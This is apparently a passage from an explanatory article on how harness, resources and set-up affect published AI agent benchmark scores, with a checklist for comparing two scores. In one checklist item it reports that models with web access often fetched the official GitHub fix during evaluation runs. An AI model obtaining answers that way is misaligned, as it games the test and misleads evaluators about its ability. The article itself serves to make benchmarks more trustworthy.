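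The demonstration covers one well-documented game, which models have probably read about in training, and Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts Fable 5 needed. It also doesn't extend to every kind of support, since a model that no longer needs a map may still need a record of its earlier reasoning. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten FireRed, but Sol did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 until its harness kept that record.

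Broader evidence on whether stronger models depend less on the harness is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models' results varied less between harnesses when a score of 0.8 counted as a pass (correlation −0.73), but not when only full marks counted (+0.16). Strong models may have had little room to vary under the easier standard.

### Comparing two published scores

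Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows how much an evaluator can disclose. It links to the full prompt, describes the tools, token limits and container, explains why 16 of the 500 tasks are missing, and lists every change to the set-up by date. An upgrade of the harness, containers and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly, so the page's main graph leaves out older results. The page also discloses that the harness shows the model how many tokens it has left after every turn. Anthropic warns that such a countdown can occasionally make Fable 5 cut its work short in very long sessions.

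To compare two agent scores, a reader needs the following for both:

- The version of the benchmark and any tasks left out. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, fixed faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and scores rose by up to 12 points, although the ranking hardly changed.
- The harness and its version, with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any messages that it adds during a run.
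- What the harness does with earlier reasoning and with conversations that grow too long.
- The reasoning effort, and whether the evaluator chose it before or after seeing the scores.
- The limits on steps, tokens, time and computing resources. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model in the same harness scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when its containers had unlimited resources than under the strictest limits.
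- Whether the agent could use the internet. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub.
- The number of runs, how much they varied, and whether another model finished any of them.

The right comparison also depends on what the reader wants to know. Epoch AI says a standardised harness is usually enough to compare models, but recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the best that current AI can do. A buyer choosing between Claude Code and Codex should compare the products as sold, including their prompts.

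Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 0.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each company ran its own tests, GPT-5.5 used Codex CLI, and Opus 4.8 completed about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts, so these scores can't establish which model is better at the tasks.
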